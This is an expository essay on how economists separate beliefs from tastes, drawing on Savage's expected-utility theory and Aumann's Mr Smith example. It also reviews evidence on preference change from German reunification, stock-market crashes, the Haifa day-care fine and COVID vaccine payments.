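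If people discover their preferences, economists can still treat tastes as an input, but they also need to include people's beliefs about their own tastes. On this view, when Alice starts buying kumquats after trying one, only her belief about her tastes has changed, though her purchases would look the same if she had acquired a new taste.

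## Whether a change of taste can be told apart from a change of belief

Maya's umbrellas raise the same difficulty as Alice's kumquats. If Maya will pay up to £5 for an umbrella, she may think the chance of rain is one half and value staying dry at £10, or she may think the chance is one quarter and value staying dry at £20. An economist who saw only her umbrella purchases could not tell which. If she later paid up to £8, the economist could not tell whether she now thought rain more likely or valued staying dry more.

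The obvious remedy is to offer her a bet on the rain that has nothing to do with umbrellas. The statistician Leonard Savage built a theory on this idea in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), which explains how to work out a person's beliefs and utilities from her choices alone.

### How Savage separates beliefs from utilities

In Savage's theory, people choose between acts, each of which has a consequence in every state of the world. For example, leaving the umbrella at home leads to a wet walk if it rains and a dry one if it doesn't. Savage assumes that a person can rank every possible act, including any bet anyone could describe to her.

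Suppose Maya would rather win £100 if it rains than win £100 if her train is late. The prize is the same, so Savage infers that she thinks rain is likelier than a late train. To turn such comparisons into numbers, he needs a finely divided set of outcomes, such as the 1,024 equally likely sequences of ten fair coin tosses. If she would rather bet on rain than on 511 of those sequences, but would rather bet on 513 of them than on rain, her probability of rain is very close to one half.

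Once Savage has a person's probabilities, he can use them to measure her utilities. If she is indifferent between £40 for certain and an even chance of £100 or nothing, then her utility for £40 is halfway between her utilities for £0 and £100.

Savage proved that this method works for anyone whose preferences meet seven postulates. One requires a complete and transitive ranking of acts. Another lets an economist comparing two acts ignore any state in which they have the same consequence. The third and fourth let the economist separate beliefs from utilities.

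Under the third postulate, which consequences are better does not depend on the state of the world. If Maya prefers £10 to £5, she must also prefer it whether she supposes that it rains or that it stays dry. The only exceptions are what Savage calls null events, in which she doesn't care what an act gives her.

Under the fourth postulate, the size of the prize does not affect which event she would rather bet on. If she prefers a £100 bet on rain to a £100 bet on a late train, she must also prefer the bet on rain when both prizes are £9. Otherwise her bets would not give a single ranking of events by likelihood.

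When someone's preferences meet all seven postulates, she acts as if she were maximising expected utility, with exactly one set of probabilities and one utility function (apart from its arbitrary zero and unit). David Kreps called this theory "the crowning glory of choice theory" (quoted in Baccelli 2019, *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*).

### Different beliefs behind the same choices

Savage's theorem yields only one set of probabilities because it represents a person's preferences by a utility function that is the same in every state. If utility can be state-dependent, meaning that the utility of an outcome varies with which state is true, many other sets of probabilities fit the same choices.

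Consider someone who faces two possible states and gets x units of utility from a prize in either of them.

| | State 1 | State 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability, first account | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Utility of the prize, first account | x | x |
| Probability × utility | 0.5x | 0.5x |
| Probability, second account | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Utility of the prize, second account | 0.625x | 2.5x |
| Probability × utility | 0.5x | 0.5x |

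In the second account, she is much more confident of state 1 but gets much less from a prize in it. Expected utility depends only on the products of probability and utility, which are the same in both accounts, so every act has the same expected utility and she makes the same choices. Both accounts therefore meet all of Savage's postulates, including the third and fourth. The recipe for constructing such alternatives is

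new utility in a state = old utility × (old probability / new probability).

An economist can multiply all of a person's utilities in a state by a positive number and adjust her probabilities to compensate, without changing the choices they predict. As Baccelli (2021) points out in *Expected Utility in 3D*, the economist could therefore attribute the same probabilities to everyone who meets Savage's postulates, however differently they behave, and treat all their differences as differences of utility. The economist could not attribute the same utilities to everyone. Except in null events, a person's choices fix which prizes she prefers in each state, how the utility gaps between them compare, and how much she dislikes risk, and multiplying the utilities doesn't change any of these.

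Some changes of taste can be identified from choices. If Maya used to pay to get out of the rain and now pays to stay in it, a change in how likely she thinks rain is can't explain the switch. But if she becomes more willing to take bets that pay when it rains, she may have come to think rain is more likely or to value money more on wet days.

### Mr Smith's bets

Robert Aumann put the best-known example of this problem to Savage in a letter. Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli (2015) imagines that Mr Smith is a surgeon who knows the procedure, and that Mrs Smith wants his opinion before she decides whether to have it. She asks a decision theorist to find out what he thinks by offering him bets.

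Suppose Mr Smith thinks success and failure are equally likely, but would enjoy money only half as much if his wife died. A prize of £100 if the operation succeeds is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50 to him, and a prize of £100 if it fails is worth 0.5 × 50 = 25. Because the first bet is worth twice as much, Savage's method gives success a probability of two thirds. Mr Smith's preferences meet every postulate, so the decision theorist could not detect the mistake from them. Mrs Smith wanted a surgeon's opinion, but the figure she gets is too high because it also reflects how much less her husband would enjoy money if she died.

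Baccelli works through this reaction and three others.

| If his wife died, Mr Smith would | Utility of £x after her death | His real probability of success | What his bets suggest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| enjoy money half as much | x/2 | 1/2 | Success has a probability of 2/3 |
| stop caring about money | the same for any x | 1/2 | Success is certain |
| become more cautious | √x | 1/2 | No consistent ranking of events |
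| renounce worldly things | −x | 2/3 | Failure is less likely than an impossible event |

The cautious husband breaks the fourth postulate because his choice between two bets changes with the size of the prize. The first bet pays if the operation fails, which has a probability of 0.5. The second pays only if the operation succeeds and he also wins a one-in-five draw, which has a combined probability of 0.1. With a prize of £100, the first bet is worth 0.5 × √100 = 5 and the second is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10, so he prefers the second. With a prize of £9, they are worth 0.5 × √9 = 1.5 and 0.1 × 9 = 0.9, so he prefers the first.

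The husband who would renounce worldly things breaks the third postulate, because after his wife's death he would rather have less money than more. Winning £1 if the operation fails would make him worse off, so he would rather bet on an impossible event, which would pay him nothing.

In these two cases the decision theorist can see that the method has failed. The case of the husband who would stop caring about money is more worrying, because he meets all the postulates. He won't pay a penny for a bet on failure, just as he wouldn't if he were sure that failure was impossible.

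### Treating the split as a convention

Savage thought the problem was serious. He told Aumann that he would live with it "until something better comes along", according to Tsakas (2023) in *Belief identification by proxy*. Many economists have also lived with the problem. They regard the assumption that utility doesn't depend on the state as a harmless convention, because the products of probability and utility are enough to predict what people will do.

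This defence is stronger than it may seem, because the two accounts often still make the same predictions after new information arrives. Suppose the person with two possible states hears a report that is three times as likely in state 1 as in state 2. By Bayes's rule, the first account's probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25, and the second's become about 0.92 and 0.08. But in both accounts, a prize in state 1 is now worth three times as much to her as the same prize in state 2.

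The two accounts make different predictions if she adopts a probability from someone else. If she accepts an expert's claim that state 1 has a probability of 0.9, the first account implies that a prize in state 1 is worth nine times as much as a prize in state 2, because 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. The second implies that it is worth only (0.9 × 0.625) / (0.1 × 2.5) = 2.25 times as much. Only an observer who knew that she had accepted the expert's figure could tell from her next bets which account was right. The convention is therefore adequate for predicting many choices, but Mrs Smith wants to know whether her husband thinks the operation will work, rather than how he will bet.

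Savage answered Aumann by describing the consequences more fully. "£50 and my wife is alive" is a different consequence from "£50 and my wife is dead", so the two can differ in utility without state-dependence. But Savage's method requires a ranking of all acts, which now include one that delivers "£50 and my wife is alive" even if the operation kills her. It is hard to know what Mr Smith could mean by ranking that act. The redescription also rules out state-dependent utility by definition, although Mrs Smith needs to find out whether her husband has it.

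Baccelli argued in 2019 that the problem is narrower in models where people don't follow expected utility theory. For example, a person might give extra weight to the worst result of each act. If an act yields 4 units of utility in state 1 and 3 in state 2, she gives the extra weight to state 2. If an economist multiplies her utilities by 0.625 in state 1 and 2.5 in state 2, they become 2.5 and 7.5, and the extra weight moves to state 1. The rescaled account therefore no longer predicts the same choices. This helps only if the economist already knows which rule she follows.

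### Evidence beyond ordinary bets

The simplest alternative is to ask Mr Smith what he believes. Economists are wary of this because people can say one thing and act on another, and bets are supposed to reveal the beliefs people act on. Edi Karni and David Schmeidler proposed a compromise that keeps the bets but adds answers to hypothetical questions.

They would ask Mr Smith to compare lotteries over combinations such as "£50 and the operation has succeeded", with a stated probability for each. These probabilities replace his own, so his answers depend only on what he values. Suppose the stated chance of success is one half, and he would give up £1 after a success in return for £2 after a failure. A pound is then worth half as much to him after a failure. His real bets gave success twice the value of failure, and dividing out the utilities gives

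success : failure = 2/1 : 1/0.5 = 2 : 2.

So he thinks they are equally likely, which is what Mrs Smith wanted to know. If he would stop caring about money after her death, his answers would reveal this too. The decision theorist would then know that his refusal to bet on failure wasn't necessarily a sign of confidence, though she still couldn't recover his probability.

Some of these comparisons describe choices Mr Smith might face if the odds were different. But Karni and Schmeidler also need him to compare "£100 and the operation has succeeded" with "£0 and the operation has failed", and nobody can choose between his wife's certain survival and her certain death. Baccelli concludes that economists can't fully solve the problem with choices alone, and that preferences have to extend to matters nobody chooses. This seems right, and it is another reason to doubt that preferences are nothing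 but choices.

The economist Jacques Drèze found a different source of evidence in people's efforts to influence events. Theorists have shown that, under some assumptions, these efforts can be used to separate people's beliefs from their utilities. In 2004 Drèze and Aldo Rustichini went further and wrote that nothing else could, which Baccelli disputes. People's influence over events can also complicate matters, as when an archer who stands to win £100 for missing the target misses on purpose. And the method doesn't work for someone like Mr Smith, who can't affect his wife's chances.

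Tsakas's more recent method needs only ordinary bets, but on a different event from the one of interest. For example, a man is paralysed by Guillain-Barré syndrome, and his wife would enjoy money more if he recovered, so her bets on his recovery are a misleading guide to her beliefs. He joins a trial in which he has an even chance of receiving a new drug or a placebo. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care which one he got, so her bets on which one he got are a reliable guide to her beliefs about that.

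Suppose some of these bets count only if he recovers, and they show that she would then think there was a 60% chance that he had the drug. Others count only if he doesn't recover, and they give 40%. If r is her probability that he will recover, the two figures must average out to the known 50%:

0.6r + 0.4(1 − r) = 0.5, so r = 0.5.

By Bayes's rule, her probability that he will recover on the placebo is then 0.4 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.4, the same as it would have been without the trial.

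Tsakas compares the drug to an instrumental variable, which statisticians use to replace a doubtful assumption with one that is easier to defend. The method still requires an assumption about what the wife cares about, and it would fail if the drug had unpleasant side effects. It also requires her to believe that the trial is random. Both assumptions are much more plausible than assuming that she would enjoy money equally whether or not her husband recovered.

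### Three ways to explain a changed preference

An economist who studies preference change has to separate beliefs from tastes at two moments and work out which has changed. In *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, Bradley (2009) sets out three models and uses them to examine the thesis that people maximise expected utility with fixed and universal tastes.

Under classical conditioning, preferences change only in response to new information. Maya has always thought that the chance of rain is 0.3 on days when the forecast is good. She hears a good forecast, adopts that probability and no longer wants an umbrella at £4. Her earlier beliefs and basic desires stay fixed, so she changes her mind only because of the forecast.

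Jeffrey conditioning, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, also lets her revise a belief without learning any fact for certain. Suppose she gives thick cloud a probability of 0.6. She gives rain a probability of 0.7 if the clouds are thick and 0.2 if they are thin, so her overall probability of rain is (0.6 × 0.7) + (0.4 × 0.2) = 0.5. She glances at the sky, which looks a little brighter, and lowers her probability of thick cloud to 0.2. Her probability of rain falls to (0.2 × 0.7) + (0.8 × 0.2) = 0.3. Her tastes have not changed, and she ends up with the same belief that the forecast would have given her.

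Generalised conditioning lets her basic desires change as well. If her beliefs stay the same, the new desirability of an action is

new value = old value + Σ (change in value of each possibility) × (its probability given the action).

When Maya comes to like getting wet, its value to her rises from 0 to 12. Going without an umbrella gives her an even chance of getting wet, so its value rises by 0.5 × 12 = 6, from 5 to 11. Buying an umbrella keeps her dry, so its value stays at 6. These are the figures in the original table of her mornings.

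If classical conditioning explained all behaviour, Becker's thesis would be both true and informative. An economist would have to identify what Maya had learned, and her new beliefs would have to match what she had previously thought that fact would imply. If she had always put the probability of rain at 0.3 after a good forecast but now acted as if it were 0.1, the forecast alone could not explain her behaviour. Jeffrey conditioning also keeps tastes fixed, so it is consistent with Becker's thesis too. But it makes the thesis too easy to defend, because an economist who can't find a new fact can still suppose that Maya had a new impression of the sky.

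Generalised conditioning drops the thesis that tastes are fixed, since it allows a change of taste as one possible explanation among others. Bradley's last model includes fixed tastes as a special case, so it is more general than Stigler and Becker's approach, although they had claimed that no other approach came close to theirs in generality and power. Bradley's earlier paper, *The kinematics of belief and desire* (2007), described a change of preference as a matter of judgement and making up one's mind, not as a mechanical result of fixed desires and new information.

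### When a model can fit any change

This generality is a problem because generalised conditioning can represent every change of preference. Bradley's model can always connect any beliefs and desires before a change to any others after it by dividing up the possibilities in some way. Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, notes this result but concentrates on whether the model is a good guide to how people should revise their preferences. He argues that it is unrealistic, omits an important way in which preferences change, and leaves out relevant information, such as how similar the new preferences are to the old ones.

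His main example is a diner who prefers Afghan food to Bangladeshi and Bangladeshi to Chinese. After trying both menus, she comes to prefer Chinese to Afghan. She can't simply add this to her old preferences, because they would then form a cycle. Three rankings would fit her new preference:

- Chinese, Afghan, Bangladeshi
- Bangladeshi, Chinese, Afghan
- Chinese, Bangladeshi, Afghan

Bradley's model permits all of these rankings and doesn't determine which she should adopt. Grüne-Yanoff thinks she should change no more than she has to, because revising preferences takes effort, old preferences preserve the results of past reasoning, and plans depend on some stability. This rules out the last ranking, which reverses both of her other preferences when reversing one would do. A rival model by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson includes this principle and lets her specify which preferences she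 would rather keep. If she is surer of her preference for Afghan over Bangladeshi food than of her preference for Bangladeshi over Chinese, she should put Chinese first and keep the other two in their current order.

Grüne-Yanoff also tries adding measures of similarity to Bradley's model, but finds that its recommendations may then be misleading. His criticism is fair if the diner knows only that she now prefers Chinese food to Afghan. But she probably knows more. A wonderful Chinese meal is a reason to move Chinese food up, and a dreadful Afghan meal is a reason to move Afghan food down. Bradley's model can use that information because it works with the value of each cuisine, whereas counting changed preferences would not distinguish these two cases.

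For economists, though, the more serious problem is that a model compatible with every change can't predict any. Critics of Stigler and Becker made the same complaint about hidden stocks of capital. Both theories need restrictions before evidence can count against them. Dietrich and List (2011), in *A model of non-informational preference change*, propose one. They describe each option along several dimensions, only some of which matter to the person, and let experience change which ones matter. After a near miss on the motorway, a car buyer may start to care about crash ratings she already knew. Her taste has changed without new information, but the model still implies that she will be indifferent between two cars that match on everything she now cares about.

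### Predictable changes and feedback

Learning about a fixed taste can also be distinguished from a real change of preference. *Stochastic Choice with Distribution-Dependent Preferences* gives the condition that learning must satisfy: the value a person now expects an option to have must equal the average of the values she expects to give it later. In the kumquat example, the person expects 3.2 units before trying one and will expect either 8 or 2 afterwards, but the average of those two values, weighted by their probabilities, is also 3.2. If she expected a higher average, she should already have raised her estimate.

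If a person rates opera at 3 and confidently expects to rate it at 6 after ten evenings, she expects more than to learn about a fixed taste. She might expect her taste to change or, as Stigler and Becker would say, expect to build up consumption capital. This test rules out pure learning but can't distinguish between those two explanations. It is also harder to apply to a group, because a thousand beginners who come to like opera more than they expected may all have started out too pessimistic.

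The paper's main result concerns the difference between exogenous and endogenous changes in preferences. In its exogenous benchmark models, someone who bought risky shares last year is more likely to buy them this year only because the earlier purchase is a sign of the kind of person she is. In the paper's own model, people infer from the record of one another's choices how preferences are distributed, and this inference affects both what they value now and how their preferences develop. For example, investors who see heavy buying of risky shares may infer that others have become bolder, and become bolder themselves.

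The paper proves that when this feedback shows up in people's choices, none of the benchmark models can reproduce those choices, however tastes drift in them. When it doesn't show up, the two kinds of model are equivalent. So data could in principle refute the assumption that preferences evolve exogenously, at least in the form the benchmark models give it. In practice, a researcher would need to know how likely people were to choose each option from many menus at many times, and few real datasets come close to that.

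The result also separates exogenous from endogenous preferences without separating tastes from beliefs. In the paper's example, an investor's hidden "preference state" can include her expected returns and private information as well as her attitude to risk. Heavy buying might therefore make her more willing to take risks, or it might persuade her that other people know something she doesn't. Bowles could accept the first explanation as a case of endogenous taste, while Becker could accept the second and still hold that tastes are stable.

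### Words and evidence

Some of the dispute between Becker and his critics is about wording. Whether Nadia has a stronger taste for music or more skill at enjoying it makes no difference if both accounts predict that she will attend the same concerts at the same prices. The same is true of any shift that an economist can absorb by dividing outcomes more finely. *The Unchanging Soul of Neoclassical Economics* (Ostapiuk, 2026) analyses Becker's approach using the philosopher Imre Lakatos's idea that scientists protect a "hard core" of assumptions by adjusting others around it. Ostapiuk counts utility maximisation as part of Becker's hard core and expects economics to change little in response to descriptive criticism. An economist determined to keep the assumption of fixed tastes can also protect it by adjusting other assumptions.

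But a question can be about more than words even if an economist can't answer it by watching bets. Mr Smith either thinks the operation will probably work or he doesn't, and his wife's life may depend on which it is. Her question has an answer, even though Savage's method can give the wrong one.

Other parts can be tested if a researcher varies beliefs and tastes separately. Suppose a woman stops eating oysters after a bad one makes her ill. She may think that oysters are dangerous, or their smell may now disgust her. If she avoided them for years, her behavior would meet Bowles's criterion of persistence but fit either explanation. If only her belief has changed, a convincing safety test should get her to eat them again. If she serves the tested oysters to her children but still won't eat them herself, her taste has changed. This is true even though the change began when she learned that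 an oyster was bad, because an experience can teach someone a fact and alter her tastes at the same time.

People who avoid shares after living through a financial crash pose the same puzzle, since they may expect another crash or may have come to dislike risk. A researcher can offer them bets on a fair coin, because the crash taught them nothing about its odds. If they used to accept an even chance of winning £150 or losing £100, and now refuse it although they are no poorer, gloomier expectations about the stock market can't fully explain the change.

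## Evidence that regimes, crises and incentives change preferences

From 1949 to 1990, East Germans lived under communism and West Germans under capitalism. In 1988, East Germans with a university degree took home 15% more on average than manual workers, compared with 70% more in the West. Reunification then put everyone under the Western system within months. If the old regimes had changed what people wanted from the state, East and West Germans should still have wanted different things once they lived under the same rules.

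### East and West Germans

Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2006), in *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, used a survey that interviews the same German households every year. In 1997 and 2002, the interviewers asked who should be responsible for the financial security of families and of people who are unemployed, ill, old or in need of care. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln counted an answer as pro-state if it was "only the state" or "mostly the state". For each question, they had about 7,000 answers from people who had lived in the East before reunification, wherever they lived later, and about 11,400 from West Germans.

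In 1997, East Germans were between 14.5 and 17 percentage points more likely to give pro-state answers in a survey than West Germans of the same age, education, occupation, income and family size. By 2002, the gap had shrunk by between 2.3 and 6.9 points, depending on the question. At that pace, it would close between 20 and 40 years after reunification. About two thirds of the change came from individuals changing their minds, and the rest came from older people dying and younger ones growing up. The same divide appeared in the 1998 vote, when the successor to the East German communist party won about 20% in the East and 1 or 2% in the West.

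East Germans also had a selfish reason to favour the state, because they gained more from redistribution. Incomes in the East were about 80% of those in the West, and unemployment was roughly twice as high. When Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln adjusted for the benefits each household was likely to receive, the gap between East and West Germans' support for the state hardly changed. When they adjusted for the money each region received from the rest of the country, it shrank by about a quarter.

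The comparison is less convincing if the two populations were different to begin with. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln thought they were much alike, because pre-war income per head was almost the same in both areas and the Social Democrats had come first in about as many constituencies in each in 1898. Sascha Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020) disagreed, using county data in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*. In 1925, manual workers made up about 47% of the labour force in what became East Germany and 36% in what became West Germany. In the December 1924 election, left-wing parties won about 41% of the vote in the later East and 25% in the later West. The border followed old state and provincial boundaries, and the share of manual workers differed by 7 percentage points even between the counties that touched it.

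About a fifth of East Germans moved west before the government built the Berlin Wall in 1961, and people who disliked communism had the most reason to go. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln argued that if East Germans were more pro-state only because others had left, each person's views should have stayed the same after 1990. Instead, they moved towards those of West Germans. This is good reason to think the new system changed people's answers, but it doesn't show how much of the 1997 gap between East and West Germans came from the old system.

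Age provides more evidence, because older East Germans had lived under communism for longer. Among people born after 1975, East Germans were only 3 to 11 points more likely than West Germans to be pro-state. Among people born in 1930 or earlier, they were 21 to 49 points more likely. Selective migration might explain part of this pattern, because those older East Germans had been adults before 1961, when they could still leave. But East Germans born from 1946 to 1960 also differed more from West Germans of the same age than those born later did. Migration can't easily explain that difference, since nobody in either group was an adult when the Wall went up.

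Interviewers asked the questions again in 2017, 27 years after reunification, and by then the gap had almost stopped closing. On support for the sick, it had narrowed by only 1.5 points in 15 years and was still 9.8 points. At that pace it would take another

9.8 / 1.5 × 15 = 98 years

to disappear. The exception was support for the unemployed, where the trend implied that the gap would close by about 2025. But even there, most of the change came from one generation replacing another. Among the 2,327 people who answered in all three years, East and West Germans did not move significantly closer after 2002 on any of the five questions.

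This weakens the earlier answer to the problem of migration, since selective migration would produce a difference that stays fixed within each person. The same pattern would appear if people formed a taste when they were young and kept it for life. West Germans became more pro-state between 1997 and 2017, so the two groups' views did not converge on a fixed Western standard.

Among roughly 870 Germans born in the 1990s, who never lived under communism, those with at least one parent from the East were more pro-state on all five questions, although the difference was statistically significant on only two. Being born in the East made no detectable difference after controlling for where the parents came from. Children's answers also resembled those of their own parents, in both East and West. Bisin and Verdier's model, in which parents try to pass on their own traits, predicts this resemblance,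 but the parents may have passed on beliefs about how the economy works rather than preferences.

Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln describe the effect of communism as a change in intrinsic preferences. But for most people, wanting the state to pay pensions is probably a derived preference, based on a desire for security in old age and a belief about who is likelier to pay. East Germans were 11 percentage points more likely than West Germans to believe that social conditions determine what a person can achieve. Controlling for that belief reduced the gap in support for the state only slightly, but researchers can control only for the beliefs they ask about. An East German who had watched the state pay pensions for forty years, and then lost her job when the government privatised her factory in the early 1990s, might trust the state more than private firms without caring any more about equality.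 The first survey also came seven years after reunification, so it can't separate the effects of communism from those of the upheaval that followed.

East Germans who moved to the West differed less than half as much from West Germans in their support for the state as those who stayed. This is weak evidence that the greater change in their surroundings altered their preferences, because they made up only 7% of the East Germans in the sample, were 11 years younger on average, and may have been less attached to the state before they left.

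### Living through a crash

People who grew up in the Great Depression have a reputation for avoiding shares. In *Depression Babies*, Malmendier and Nagel (2011) tested this with American household surveys from 1960 to 2007. They compared people by the returns on shares they had lived through, controlling for age, survey year and household characteristics. People who had lived through low returns said they were less willing to take financial risks. They were also less likely to own shares, and those who did own shares put less of their money into them.

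Recent returns had a stronger effect than distant ones, particularly on young people. If the weight a person gives to each year falls in a straight line from last year back to her birth, last year makes up about one fifteenth of a 30-year-old's lifetime average return and one thirtieth of a 60-year-old's. If shares lose 40% in that year instead of gaining 10%, the younger person's average falls by 3.3 percentage points and the older person's by 1.7. *Macroeconomic experiences and risk taking of euro area households* (Ampudia Fraile and Ehrmann, 2017) found a substantial effect in Europe too, although households there seemed to discount the past more quickly than American ones.

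Part of this effect probably comes from beliefs. Malmendier and Nagel also found that people who had lived through low returns were more pessimistic about future returns, and that those who had lived through low bond returns were less likely to own bonds. Avoiding an investment after it has done badly looks more like expecting it to do badly again than like a general dislike of risk. A greater dislike of risk should move people away from shares and perhaps towards bonds, which are usually safer.

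Bulgaria provides a clearer case of a changed belief. In *Once Bitten, Twice Shy*, Valev found that people who had lost money in a banking crisis were significantly more likely to expect another one 12 years later, even though the banks and the economy had improved greatly. The effect appeared only among less informed people. This fits a mistaken or outdated belief that better information can correct, and is not evidence that their tastes had changed.

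A survey of clients of a large Italian bank points the other way. Researchers asked the same people in 2007 and 2009 about a gamble with a 50% chance of winning €10,000, which is worth €5,000 on average. Before the financial crisis, clients valued the gamble as much as about €4,000 for certain. After the crisis, they valued it as much as €2,500 for certain. The share of clients who wanted to take no financial risk rose from 16% to 43%.

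The odds were stated, so pessimism about the stock market can't explain the change. But clients who had lost savings or feared for their jobs might have become more careful without any change in their tastes. Other surveys from those years found larger changes in beliefs. In monthly surveys of brokerage clients from April 2008 to March 2009, expected returns fluctuated more than attitudes to risk. British investors cut their risky investments in line with their expectations of lower returns and higher risk.

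In all these surveys, the effect of a crash is also hard to isolate because people who lived through one lived through much else. Someone who grew up in the 1930s, for example, also saw a world war. Lejarraga, Woike and Hertwig (2016), in *Description and experience*, therefore created crashes in a laboratory. They gave 200 participants, with an average age of 25, an imaginary €100 each to divide between Spanish shares and a savings account. Participants chose a new division for each simulated month and were paid according to how well they did. The share returns came from the real Spanish index between July 1999 and September 2013, with false dates so that nobody would recognise it.

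The index fell by 57% early in this period. One group of 50 invested throughout the period, while another group of 50 saw the early fall only on a graph and started investing in month 100. The other two groups didn't know about the early fall. One started investing in month 40, just before prices rose for five years, and the other saw those five years on a graph and started in month 100. The researchers then compared how all four groups invested from month 100, when a second crash began.

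| How people learned about the market | Share of money in stocks, early crash included | Share of money in stocks, early crash left out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From a graph | 37% | 38% |
| By investing | about 22% | about 27% |

Seeing the early crash on a graph made almost no difference, while investing through it seems to have lowered later investment by about 5 points. The difference between the rows is larger. Even people who had started with five good years later held fewer shares than people who had only looked at graphs, so watching one's own money rise and fall seems to have mattered more than the early crash. In a second experiment, the researchers reversed the market and found that people who had lived through a boom took more risk than those who hadn't. A third experiment suggested that differences in wealth didn't explain the gap. In the researchers' statistical model, the gap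 came from greater risk aversion among people who had experienced losses.

The same team, Lejarraga, Woike and Hertwig, later measured expectations and risk preferences directly in *What makes depression babies different* (2024). They paid investors for accurate market predictions to give them a reason to report their real expectations. As before, people who had experienced a crash took less risk than people who had learned about it from a description. But the researchers found no discernible change in either their expectations or their risk preferences. Investors who disliked risk more invested more cautiously, but investors' predictions had no significant relationship with how much risk they took.

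This result is hard to explain, because beliefs and tastes together are supposed to account for choices. Perhaps both changed by amounts too small to detect. Or perhaps the investors who lost money early settled into a habit of holding few shares, without becoming more pessimistic or more afraid of risk in general. Bowles would count such a habit as a preference, because he defines preferences broadly, while Stigler and Becker would explain it by the cost of making a new decision. A researcher could test their explanation by paying people to reconsider their investments from scratch.

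### The Haifa day-care fine

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports a 1998 study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Parents had to collect their children by 4 p.m., but some came late and a teacher had to wait with the children. The researchers counted late arrivals for four weeks, then had six randomly chosen centres introduce a fine of 10 shekels per child for parents at least ten minutes late. The fine was about what a babysitter charged for 30 to 40 minutes, and the centres dropped it after twelve weeks.

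| | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | First weeks of the fine (5–8) | Whole period of the fine (5–16) | After the fine (17–20) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 12.3 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

*Average number of late arrivals per centre per week*

Late arrivals roughly doubled in the centres with the fine and stayed high after it ended. Ten centres is a small sample, but chance is an unlikely explanation. The six centres with the fine had the six largest increases, which would have had a 1 in 210 chance of happening if the fine had made no difference.

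The result is the best-known example of crowding out. On this reading, parents used to feel guilty about keeping a teacher waiting. Once lateness had a price, they came to see it as a service they could buy, and the guilt didn't return when the price fell to zero.

Gneezy and Rustichini also describe an explanation in which nobody's tastes changed. The contract gave the hours but specified no penalty for lateness. Parents might have worried that if they were late too often, the owner would do something drastic, such as exclude the child. When the owner introduced a small fine instead, they concluded that a fine was the worst they had to fear. They came late a little more often, saw that nothing else happened, and carried on. They kept that knowledge after the fine ended. In the formal version, some owners can exclude a child and others can only impose a fine. Parents initially think the two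 types equally likely, and they learn the owner's type from her actions.

Suppose a father would gain time worth 15 shekels by arriving twenty minutes late, and thinks each late arrival carries a 1% chance of a penalty that would cost him 2,000 shekels.

| | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected cost of a worse penalty | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine | 0 | 10 | 0 |
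| Total cost of being late | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Is he late? | No | Yes | Yes |

Every number could stay the same if the first row were the cost of guilt instead of the expected cost of a worse penalty. Counting late arrivals therefore can't show whether the parent stopped fearing a worse penalty or stopped feeling guilty. Moving him to another day-care centre might. If he had only learned what to expect from the first owner, that would tell him little about the next one, so he should be punctual again, at least until he found out what she was like. If he had stopped feeling guilty about keeping teachers waiting, he would probably be late there too. The study didn't follow parents to other centres.

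The gradual rise in late arrivals over the first few weeks is consistent with parents testing the owner, but also with a norm that weakened as each parent saw others come late. The slight further rise after the fine ended is consistent with both explanations too, since coming late was then free.

It isn't clear how general the effect is. In 2020, legal researchers turned the day-care case into an online survey, and respondents said they would be late less often if there were a fine. When the researchers removed the fine, the answers returned to their original level. The researchers saw very little sign of crowding out, and the fine didn't change respondents' worries about other penalties in the way the learning account requires. People who imagine a fine may respond differently from people stuck at work at four o'clock, so the survey doesn't overturn the Haifa result, but it suggests that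 the effect needs conditions that a written description leaves out. Gneezy and Rustichini never claimed that all fines backfire, and thought that a very large one would probably have stopped parents from coming late.

### Paying people to get vaccinated

The COVID-19 pandemic led to many tests of payments. In May 2021, Ohio announced a weekly $1 million lottery for adults who had received at least one vaccine dose, and college scholarships for teenagers. Sethi reports that the programme awarded $5.6 million in prizes and that researchers still disagree about whether it worked. Two teams found significant increases in vaccination, while a third found a negligible effect that might have been negative. The lottery was not a randomised experiment, so each team had to estimate how many people in Ohio would have got vaccinated without it.

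Randomised trials avoid that problem, but their results also differed. In Sweden, Pol Campos-Mercade and colleagues (2021) found that a payment of 200 kronor (about $24) raised vaccination by 4.2 percentage points from a base of about 72%. In the United States, Tom Chang and colleagues (2021) offered payments to people who were still unvaccinated months after vaccines became widely available. According to Sethi, that trial found negative effects among vaccine-hesitant people.

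Total vaccinations can rise even if payment crowds out some people's motivation to get vaccinated. Suppose that 720 of 1,000 Swedes would have got vaccinated without payment, many of them out of concern for others. If payment persuaded 60 of the other 280 but put off 18 of the 720, the net gain would be 42 people, or 4.2 percentage points. Counting only vaccinations can't distinguish this from a case where payment persuaded 42 people and put off nobody.

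To tell whether payments have crowded out other motives, researchers need to see what people do when nobody pays them. Florian Schneider, Campos-Mercade and others (2023) followed up the Swedish trial and found that the payments had not harmed later vaccination, morals, trust or perceived safety, and they could rule out even small negative effects. This is unusually direct evidence against crowding out, in a case where critics of payments would have expected crowding out to occur.

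The American result also doesn't fit crowding out in the usual sense very well. People who had gone without a vaccine for months probably had little moral motivation for money to weaken. They might instead have taken the offer as a sign that the vaccine was risky, since people don't usually have to be paid to accept something good. That would be a change of belief, which a doctor's reassurance could reverse more easily than it could restore a lost sense of duty.

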